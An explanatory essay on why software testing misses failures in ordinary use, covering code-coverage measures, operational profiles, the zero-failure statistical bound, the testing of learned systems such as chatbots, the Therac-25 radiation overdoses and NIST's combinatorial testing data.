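# Why testing misses failures in the ordinary use of software and AI systems

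## What test coverage measures and what it leaves out

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. There are nearly always too many inputs to try them all, so SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a reference guide for software engineers, describes testing as a check on a finite set of cases picked from a usually infinite domain. Test coverage is the share of some countable set, such as lines of code, combinations of settings, or situations that users get into, that those cases exercise. Engineers use it to judge when they have tested enough. Learned systems, such as chatbots, get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Their developers must also decide when they have tested enough, but much of what engineers count in an ordinary program has no counterpart in a learned one.

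### Three sources of failure

A payment app that splits restaurant bills can fail on a novel input, one unlike anything its developers provided for, such as a new currency for which it has no exchange rate. It can fail on a hostile input, such as a database command that someone types into the field for a diner's name, hoping the app will execute it. It can also fail when a user clears the list of diners to start again and taps "split" before adding anybody, which makes the app divide the bill by zero and crash.

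The app's developers would not be surprised that people clear lists and tap buttons in an awkward order. The crash comes from expected but unanticipated use, meaning something developers would agree users do, but whose effect on the system nobody worked out or tested. An investigator can check both parts of this definition. The first check is to ask the developers whether users ever do this, preferably before the developers hear about the crash, since hindsight makes most things look expected. The second is to search the design documents and the tests for any sign that someone worked out the consequences.

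The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An attacker looks for weak spots, so the frequencies of past use are a poor guide to what he will try. For a novel input, there may be no past use to consult. For expected use, the developers already have the information or could collect it, but they lack a test that uses it. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, make a similar distinction when they ask how far performance drops on real-world data and, separately, whether an adversary could cause the drop.

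### Faults, failures and oracles

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a failure as a run whose outputs do not conform to the requirements, and a fault as the defect a programmer must correct to stop that failure from recurring. In the bill-splitting app, the crash is the failure and the missing check for an empty list is the fault. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing harm if no one triggers it.

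If the requirements for the app don't cover an empty list, it is unclear whether the crash violates them. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, avoids this problem by saying that a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. John Musa, who developed much of this field at Bell Labs, later took a similar approach in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for practitioners, where he judges failure against user needs. The broader definition is more useful for expected but unanticipated use, which the requirements tend not to cover.

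To notice a failure, a tester needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function that returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable" for some test runs and nothing for others. Detecting a crash takes almost no oracle, but detecting that a share of 12.40 is wrong requires someone or something to know that the right amount is 12.60. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct behaviour. A tester who wants to rely on a clean result needs soundness above all. Where no specification or automatic check exists, a person has to judge the output, which is slow and costly.

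### Coverage of code

The oldest coverage measures count parts of the program text. NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) ranks them from weak to strong.

Statement coverage requires tests to run every executable statement at least once. It is easy to achieve but can miss errors. Suppose a program should divide z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. One test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division, but the test would also pass if the programmer had mistakenly typed "or" instead of "and".

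Branch coverage, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false during testing. For the decision "A or B", a test with A true and B false and a test with both false are enough. Because B is false in both tests, they cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A" alone.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) avoids this problem by requiring tests that show each condition, by itself, can change the outcome of its decision. For "A or B", the two tests above need a third, with only B true. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. With 36 inputs, MC/DC requires at least 37 tests, while trying every combination at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years.

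MC/DC became prominent through its use in aviation. Developers long followed DO-178B when seeking approval for airborne software from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This guidance grouped software into levels by how serious a failure would be. It required statement coverage for levels A to C, branch coverage for levels A and B, and MC/DC only for level A, the software on which continued safe flight and landing depends. Its successor, DO-178C, still includes MC/DC. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one.

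Under this guidance, engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests reached. Code that no test reached may point to a forgotten requirement or an unintended function. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against the shortcut of writing tests from the code itself, because such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. The bill-splitting app's fault is a missing check, which coverage cannot reveal because it only measures code that exists.

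### Two tests that cover everything and miss the crash

The relevant part of the app might look like this, where x is the bill, d the number of diners and y each diner's share:

```
d = 1
if A then d = 0
if B then y = x / d
```

A stands for "the user clears the list" and B for "the user taps split". A tester runs two tests, and both pass. In the first, only A is true, so d becomes 0, but the program doesn't divide and ends normally. In the second, only B is true, so the program divides the bill by 1 and returns the right share.

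Together, the tests run every statement, and each of the two decisions comes out both true and false. They also achieve MC/DC, which requires nothing more for a decision with a single condition. (Single-condition decisions are the most common kind. In the software of five airborne units that Hayhurst and colleagues cite, about 81% of some 20,000 logical expressions had just one condition.) The tests therefore score 100% on all three measures, but the app still crashes when a user clears the list and then taps "split".

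How much this matters depends on how people use the app. If A and B each occur in 10% of sessions, independently of each other, the sessions divide as follows:

| What the user does | Share of sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | works |
| Clears the list only | 9% | works |
| Taps "split" only | 9% | works |
| Both | 1% | crashes |

At 100,000 sessions a day, that is a thousand crashes a day. This estimate assumes that A and B are independent, so it is probably too low. People who clear a list of diners are likely to be in the middle of splitting a bill, and if everyone who did A also did B, the failure rate would be 10%.

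The coverage measures miss the crash because they treat each decision separately, while the failure needs a particular route through both. Engineers call this an interaction failure, meaning that two or more conditions, each harmless alone, have to occur together. Covering every route would catch it and would take only four tests here, but twenty such decisions in a row make about a million routes. Testers can use fewer tests by following the data. The "all-uses" criterion requires them to exercise each link between a place where the program sets a variable and a place where it later uses that value. One such link runs from "d = 0" to the division, and any test of that link crashes the program. Hayhurst and colleagues note that the structural coverage objectives of DO-178B include no explicit criterion of this type, although a separate objective deals with data and control coupling between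 components.

### Testing by frequency of use

Musa's approach starts from the users instead of the code. A system's operational profile lists the operations users perform and how often they perform each. Testers divide their test cases among the operations in the same proportions, giving extra weight to those that are rare but critical. Musa's StickyMinds article uses the example of a call-forwarding service, adapted from a real AT&T project, with 500 test cases to allocate. Processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 test cases. Within each operation, testers group inputs that the program should handle alike, such as all forwarding numbers inside the local calling area, and choose among the groups with equal probability.

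In Musa's experience, the frequencies of use usually existed already on the business side of the company, where someone had to estimate them to show that the product would make money. Musa (1993) points out in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* that if these frequencies guide testing and the schedule cuts it short, the most-used operations will have had the most testing.

An operational profile can still miss the crash in the bill-splitting app. If the profile lists "clear the list" and "tap split" at 10% each, and the tester tests them separately, the result is the same two tests that passed. To catch the crash, the tester has to sample whole sessions, in which the two actions sometimes occur together. Musa's procedure allows for this in its later stage, load testing, which runs the test cases simultaneously and at random times, with full interaction between them.

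Testing based on code structure and testing based on real use serve different purposes. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish "debug testing", which looks for defects to remove, from "operational testing", which assesses how reliable the software already is. Suppose a faulty line runs in one session out of a million and fails whenever it runs. Full statement coverage requires a test that runs the line and so exposes the fault, whereas a tester sampling sessions from real use would need about three million for a 95% chance of encountering it. The structural tests missed the list-clearing crash, however, while 299 sessions drawn at random from real use give a 95% chance of encountering it. A coverage figure, however high, does not indicate how often users will see a failure.

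A failure count from debug testing, taken at face value, doesn't show how often software will fail in ordinary use either. Musa and Ackerman describe a case from Hewlett-Packard, where engineers tried to make the built-in software of a computer terminal fail by testing it much harder than customers would use it. Even after adjustment for the hours customers used their terminals, the failure rate in testing was 47,805 times the rate in the field. The engineers applied that factor to a second terminal and predicted failures at 1.41% a year; the observed figure was 1.58%. The prediction was close, but it depended on having field data from a very similar product.

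### What a clean run of tests allows one to conclude

Testers often see no failures at all. If they drew their tests from real use, they can turn that result into a number.

Let p be the share of real sessions in which the program fails, and let a tester draw n sessions at random. Each session passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

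(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

This is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n failure-free random tests.

| Clean tests | Zero-failure bound | Failures per million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
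| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A thousand clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty batches of a thousand tests would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because calculating that probability would require the tester to say how likely the various rates were before testing began. No number of clean tests brings the bound down to zero. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, write that testing cannot prove a program has no faults unless it tries every input.

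The derivation also assumes that the tests are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities, and this assumption is easy to break. A thousand tests made up of ten rewordings of each of a hundred situations may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, which would put the bound nearer 3%.

The tests must also come from real use. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes the population to sample as all possible scenarios of use, each with its true frequency. If testers of the bill-splitting app never clear the list, even a million passing tests provide no evidence about the 1% of sessions that crash. Use also shifts after release, and Lyu notes that abrupt changes can make software less reliable even when the code hasn't changed.

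Finally, the bound assumes an oracle that recognises every failure. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as rules of thumb that sometimes point to the wrong decision. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, the tester sees failures at a rate of p/2, and a clean run supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The bound does not apply at all to types of failure that the oracle never catches.

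### What changes when the behaviour is learned

Most of these methods depend on a written description of what the program should do. Kroll and Berzins explain that the developers of a learned system instead choose a data set and a training objective, which leave the specification implicit, and they ask what one can then verify the system against. Developers can set explicit limits, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm, and verify those. But this guarantee covers only what the limits describe, and Kroll and Berzins caution that it rests on assumptions that are hard to validate.

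Code coverage means little for a neural network. In an ordinary program, a branch often represents a case that someone had in mind, such as an empty list or a foreign currency. A neural network's code is largely a sequence of multiplications and additions that runs in much the same way for every input, and differences in its behaviour come from millions or billions of learned numbers. A single question to a chatbot can therefore execute nearly every line of code, so even 100% statement coverage shows almost nothing about how thoroughly the chatbot has been tested. Researchers have proposed counting the network's active neurons instead.

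Inputs are harder to list when they are written in ordinary language. Musa could sort telephone numbers into local and long-distance because the program treated them as two cases, but requests in ordinary sentences have no such boundaries. Two wordings that look equivalent to a tester may lead the system to different answers, and the conversation so far is also part of the input. Kroll and Berzins point out that any data set is a limited picture of the world, so a practical one cannot cover an unbounded range of events. They conclude that performance in real use is *necessarily* lower than in testing, which seems too strong, because a test set can also happen to be harder than daily use.

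The zero-failure bound applies to chatbots better than the coverage measures do, because its derivation does not depend on code, branches or a list of input classes. It holds for a chatbot exactly as for the bill-splitting app, provided that the tests are independent draws from real use and the oracle is reliable. Both conditions are harder to meet for a chatbot. The question "how should I word this letter to my landlord?" has no single right output, so the oracle is a person or another model that judges the answer. Barr and colleagues allow for oracles that return a probability instead of a verdict, and show that repeated judgements can increase confidence if each is sufficiently better than a coin toss. Repetition helps much less if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

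Many learned systems also give different outputs for the same input, because they choose among likely continuations partly at random. SWEBOK notes that the input alone does not fully specify a test of a nondeterministic system. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly in one run out of ten, a tester who asks it once has a 90% chance of recording a pass, and would have to ask it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once. Those 29 runs are evidence about that question only. To estimate how often users in general will meet a failure, the tester would do better to ask 29 different questions drawn from real use, each in a fresh run.

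## The Therac-25: a practised operator's quick correction

The bill-splitting app crashed when a user did two things in a particular order. A failure can also depend on how quickly one action follows another. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, had a fault of this kind, which led to two fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the Tyler overdoses and four others between 1985 and 1987 from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

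### Two overdoses at Tyler

The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments, and the computer had to rotate the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, the patient received a massive overdose. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, explains that such machines traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

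On 21 March 1986, an operator at Tyler was preparing to treat a man's back with electrons. At the terminal outside the treatment room, she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a second shock.

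His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second. He died five months later. The display showed an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so the operator's test oracle failed at the same moment as the machine.

Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made and corrected the same slip while treating another man for skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the patient died on 1 May.

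### Eight seconds

The Therac-25's computer ran several tasks side by side. One read the keyboard and stored the operator's choice of beam in two bytes of shared memory. A setup task used one byte to choose the beam settings and then adjusted the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. Another task used the other byte to position the turntable. At Tyler, they interacted as follows:

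| What the operator did | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Typed "x" | The setup task loaded the X-ray settings and began adjusting the magnets |
| Moved to the bottom of the screen | The keyboard task marked the prescription as complete |
| Moved up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom, all within eight seconds | The screen showed "e" and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the setup task kept the X-ray settings |
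| Pressed "B" to turn the beam on | The machine fired at X-ray strength with the electron equipment in place |

Programmers call this a race condition, in which two tasks share data and the result depends on which task reaches it first. Similarly, if one cook in a kitchen reads an order slip before the waiter corrects it and another reads it afterwards, the plate will hold half of each order even though the slip is now right.

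The software did contain a check for corrections made while the magnets were moving. Simplified further from the pseudocode in *Medical Devices*, it worked like this:

```
turn FLAG on
for each magnet:
    adjust the magnet
    while waiting for it to settle:
        if FLAG is on:
            if the operator has changed the beam type: start again
    turn FLAG off
```

The last line is in the wrong place. It clears the flag after the first magnet is set, so the program ignores any correction made while it is setting the others. After the accidents, AECL changed the program to clear the flag only once all the magnets were set. AECL also had to fix the marker for a complete prescription, which recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen and so stayed on when the operator went back up to edit.

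Typing speed mattered because the whole correction had to fit inside the eight seconds. The Tyler operator had held her job for some time and had become fast. AECL had also sped up data entry by letting operators press return to copy existing values, after they complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. A beginner making the same correction slowly would not have triggered the fault.

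This was expected use, since AECL had built editing keys for exactly such corrections. Whoever wrote the check had evidently also thought about an operator changing the beam type while the magnets moved. But apparently nobody worked out or tested what would happen if the change came a few seconds later.

### Reproducing Malfunction 54

The day after the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine's calibration satisfactory, and the centre put it back into service on 7 April, four days before the second accident.

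This time Hager took the machine out of use and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine account of the accidents, describes them staying at the console on the Friday night and retyping the prescription for hours until the message appeared. They worked out that the malfunction depended on the speed of editing. Hager still needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

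The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error. He succeeded only after Hager told him to type quickly. The engineers had the machine, the source code and a description of the accident, but they evidently did not think to test the machine at a practised operator's typing speed.

### A clean record on an older machine

AECL had taken some of the Therac-25's software from an earlier model, the Therac-20. When Therac-20 users heard about the Tyler accidents, some checked their own machines. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, could not reproduce the error at first. But he had noticed that whenever a new class of students began to use his machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual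 ways. By experimenting, Borger linked the blown fuses to certain editing sequences and traced the problem to the same fault as in the Therac-25.

The fault injured nobody on the Therac-20, because that machine had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. Suppose the fault occurs in a share p of sessions, and the hardware stops a share c of those before the beam reaches the patient. The share of sessions that injure someone is then

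p × (1 − c)

If the hardware stops every case, c is 1 and the injury rate is zero, however large p is. The Therac-20's clean injury record therefore gave no information about how often its software failed. The blown fuses did, but nobody had a reason to connect them to software failures until the accidents at Tyler. When AECL moved the software to a machine without the protective circuits, c fell and the fault could reach patients.

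AECL nevertheless treated past operation as evidence. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had had 2,700 hours of testing. Leveson and Turner report that, when users questioned him, he clarified that this meant "2,700 hours of use". He was also apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

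In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson (2017) argues that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the system around it. Engineers who reuse a program can count its earlier hours of use as evidence of safety only if the new system keeps the safeguards the old one had then, or if someone recorded how often those safeguards had to act.

### Which tests would have caught the fault

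Code coverage would not have caught this bug. Two tests are enough to cover the simplified loop above. In the first, the operator corrects nothing. The flag is on for the first magnet and off for the rest, so the check on the flag comes out both ways. In the second, the operator changes the beam type during the first magnet's wait, and the program correctly starts again. Both tests pass, and together they run every line, take every branch and, as with the bill-splitting app, satisfy MC/DC. The fuller pseudocode needs a few more tests, such as one with a reset command, but none of them has to include a late correction.

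Stricter structural criteria do no better here. The all-uses criterion, which catches the bill-splitting crash, requires a test that runs from "turn FLAG off" to the next check of the flag, but the first test already does that. Covering every route through the loop would not help either, because the setup task runs the same lines in the same order whether a correction arrives late or not at all. The two runs differ only in the keyboard task's actions and their timing.

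Practised operators would have had a better chance of triggering the failure in testing, but nobody has years of practice on a new machine before its release. Even practised operators could easily have missed it. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Across all sites, Leveson writes, the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 treatments without an overdose are compatible with a rate of one overdose in every 10,000, which is far too high for a machine that can kill. Operators also became faster with practice, so the early months without an accident were probably weaker evidence of safety than their number suggests.

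The students in Chicago, however, triggered the same fault because they were new. A test team made up only of experts would have missed their odd editing sequences. The testers needed to cover the different ways people edit, including the order and speed of their keystrokes. An operational profile that listed "correct the beam type" as one operation, with its frequency, would not have captured those differences.

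A simple automated test could have exposed the failure. With nobody in the treatment room, a script could enter "x", wait a set time, change it to "e" and turn the beam on. Testing delays from zero to ten seconds in half-second steps would take 21 runs, and several would probably fall in the period when the program ignored corrections. The tester would also need a reliable way to tell whether a run had failed. Malfunction 54 alone might not have caused alarm, since a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The displayed dose was misleading, and even Hager's instrument at first saturated at about 804 rads. Comparing the turntable's position with the beam settings would have revealed the mismatch directly.

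Another option is to search a model of the machine instead of running it. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) does this for a small model of the Therac-25 in which an operator chooses a mode, confirms it and fires the beam. The safety rule is that X-ray beams may fire only with the filter in place. The model obeys this rule when the operator follows the normal steps, even with extra presses of the enter key, but it can break the rule if the operator selects the mode again. The result is encouraging, but the modellers knew about the accidents. To find the fault this way beforehand, AECL would have needed to model the turntable and the beam as separate processes without the accidents to suggest doing so.

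Edward Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. The machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. He concluded that designers must prevent catastrophic results when such errors occur. He is right that testing is unlikely to find *every* error. The 21-run script would work only because it varies the one delay that mattered, and a tester who did not suspect that delay would have had many others to try.

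Researchers now vary when a user makes a correction in tests of language models. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests models on website tasks in which a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of the request at different points. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) stops a model partway through its written reasoning, inserts new information and lets it continue. Both include the timing of the change in the test input, as tests of the Therac-25 needed to do.

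### Another fault at Yakima

AECL first tried to keep operators from triggering the failure. In an April 1986 letter, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards. AECL then began work on a plan of software and hardware changes, while hospitals continued to treat patients.

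In January 1987, a different fault caused a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, to give a man an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. While the machine was getting ready, the software repeatedly ran a setup routine that added one to a counter each time. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter could hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator had moved the turntable to a position meant only for lining up the patient. He then gave the ordinary "set" command to return it to the treatment position, and the counter happened to be at zero at that moment.

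This failure did not depend on the operator's skill or speed. If a tester's command were equally likely to arrive on any pass, it would arrive when the counter was at zero once in 256 attempts on average, and the tester would need about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

Leveson and Turner warn against treating either fault as *the* cause of the accidents. "There is always another software bug," they write, and AECL's record supports them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company blamed a switch, though it could not show that the switch was defective. It modified the switch and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner call it "misleading and dangerous" to blame a software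 error and stop there, because this leaves the wider causes in place, including a design that relied on software alone for safety, minimal testing of the software by itself, and poor follow-up of accident reports.

They also caution that most computer-related accidents, unlike this one, come from omissions in the requirements and not from coding errors like these two. More careful testing against the requirements would not find such omissions.

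AECL's final repairs corrected the software and added safeguards that did not depend on finding every bug: a hardware interlock on the turntable, an independent monitor of its position, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose, but the company had not yet installed them.

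## NIST's failure counts: how many conditions it takes to cause a failure

The bill-splitting app crashes when two conditions occur together, and the Tyler overdoses required a correction at a particular moment. Two cases are too few to show how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting the conditions involved in real failures, using failure reports. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares the counts for several kinds of software. If no failure in one kind of software takes more than four conditions, a tester who covers every combination of four will trigger them all, however many other inputs remain untried.

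### Counting conditions in failure reports

The count is the number of conditions that must hold at the same time for the failure to occur. For a microwave oven that fails only with the power on "High" and the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two. Kuhn's 2012 slides, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, include a real example, a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute.

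*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, by Wallace and Kuhn, examined 15 years of FDA data on recalls caused by software failures. None of these failures killed or injured anyone, so the data exclude accidents like the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Only 109 of the 342 recalls were described in enough detail to count the conditions needed to cause the failure. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 106 of those 109 flaws (97%), and the most complex failure needed four conditions.

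Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, did the same for early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They read 194 Mozilla bug reports, all marked as critical and fixed, and 171 from Apache. More than 70% of the failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. For the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large scientific data system that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was still developing.

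Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST handbook, repeat the figures for these four groups and add a fifth, network security products. Each entry is the share of failures that needed at most that many conditions:

| Conditions | Medical devices (in use) | Mozilla (in development) | Apache (in development) | NASA system (in development) | Network security (in use, added later) |
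|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

The 2004 table also contains partial results from other researchers. In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two classes of bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interface. In a sample of functions from 15 commercial operating systems, single values triggered more than 80% of the errors that testers detected.

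The counts may be low because most decisions in a program are simple. The handbook reports that in the airborne software mentioned earlier, 94% of "if" and "while" statements depend on at most two variables and 98% on at most three. These figures are close to those in the NASA column. In the other columns, failures tend to need more conditions than a typical decision contains, as the bill-splitting crash does.

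Incomplete reports make the counts uncertain. If all 233 unclassified medical recalls had needed three or more conditions, tests of all pairs would have exposed only 31% of the 342 flaws. If none of them had, the figure would be 99%. The true figure is probably closer to 99%, but the unclassified recalls may well be the harder ones, because people struggle to describe a failure that they cannot reproduce. Kuhn and Reilly also warn that people may have found the easier bugs. Some counts could instead be too high, because Apache users often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two mattered.

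### Failures that escape testing can be simple

Kuhn and colleagues found that released software did not need more conditions to fail than software still in development, although one would expect testing to have removed the faults that are easy to trigger. Two conditions were enough to cause 97% of the failures in the medical devices, which were finished products in use, compared with 70% to 93% in the three development projects. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft seems to fit the expectation, since it failed after a complex series of events, but they conclude that it is not safe to assume that failures in released software always come from rare combinations.

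They point to two famous failures, each caused by a single condition. On the US Navy ship *Yorktown*, a zero in a database field caused a division by zero, which brought down the local network and disabled the ship. The bill-splitting app's empty list also causes a division by zero, with smaller consequences. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, caused a numerical conversion to fail.

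However, this compares different products, not the same product before and after release. Kuhn and Reilly suggest that the browser and server may simply be larger and more complex than most medical devices. The network security products were also in use, but only 17% of their failures needed a single condition, the lowest share in the table. In the handbook, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the easy faults first. SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, repeats this explanation in a tutorial that adds several later data sets, where again no failure needed more than six conditions.

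These findings are compatible if easy faults disappear in proportion to how much people use the software. Kuhn's slides put the number of users in the hundreds for the medical devices and the hundreds of millions for the network software. An easy fault could remain for years in a device with a few hundred users. Even in the network software, 62% of failures needed no more than two conditions. A developer who learns that testing missed a failure therefore has little reason to assume that it needed an unusual combination of conditions.

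A failure that takes only a few conditions to trigger can still be rare in use, since a single condition can be as rare as one account number in a million. A tester still needs the operational profile to learn how often the failure will occur.

### Covering every pair without trying everything

Testers who want to use these counts need to measure how many combinations their tests include. T-way coverage is the share of possible value combinations, counted across every set of t factors, that a test set includes. A test set that includes all of them is called a covering array.

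Suppose the tester of the bill-splitting app considers three yes/no factors: whether the user clears the list, taps "split" and adds a tip. Trying everything takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Clears the list | Taps "split" | Adds a tip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | works |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | works |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | works |
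| 110 | yes | yes | no | crashes |

The table includes all four yes/no combinations for each pair of the three factors. With three pairs, that makes 12 combinations to cover. Each test covers three of them, one for each pair, so four tests are enough, with no combination repeated.

The last test catches the crash that two tests missed despite scoring 100% on the code coverage measures. Those two tests included only two of the four combinations of clearing and tapping. Measuring their 2-way coverage for that pair, which was 50%, would have shown the tester what was missing. The new array contains only four of the eight possible triples, so it would still miss a failure that needs a "yes" to all three.

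The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Kuhn and colleagues take a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations. With k inputs of v values, the number of t-way combinations to cover is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t inputs out of k. Each test sets all the inputs at once and so covers C(k, t) combinations. Dividing one by the other shows that a tester needs at least vᵗ tests. In practice some overlap is unavoidable, and the real number may be two or three times as high.

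| Combinations to cover | How many there are | Minimum tests | Tests in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19,000 | 100 | 180 |
| All fours | 48,450,000 | 10,000 | roughly 20,000 |
| All sixes | 38.8 billion | 1,000,000 | perhaps 2 to 3 million |
| Everything | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

At a hundred tests a second, covering every combination of values for any four factors takes a little over three minutes, while testing every possible combination of all the factors would take about 32 billion years. Adding factors requires few extra tests, because the total grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors, but advises testers to keep each factor to fewer than about ten values.

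*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test sets for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a test set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

NIST calls testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", though its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds "within reason!" and concedes that such testing cannot guarantee finding every defect. The limit of six conditions was observed in past failures, and a new program could have a failure that requires more.

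### What the tester has to list first

Before generating any tests, the tester has to list the factors and, as in Musa's method, group their values into classes. Suppose the tester of the bill-splitting app divides the number of diners into "one", "two to ten" and "more than ten". A covering array built from these classes can reach 100% coverage without including an empty list of diners, because coverage is measured only over the values the tester included. Expected but unanticipated use causes failures at the values the tester left out.

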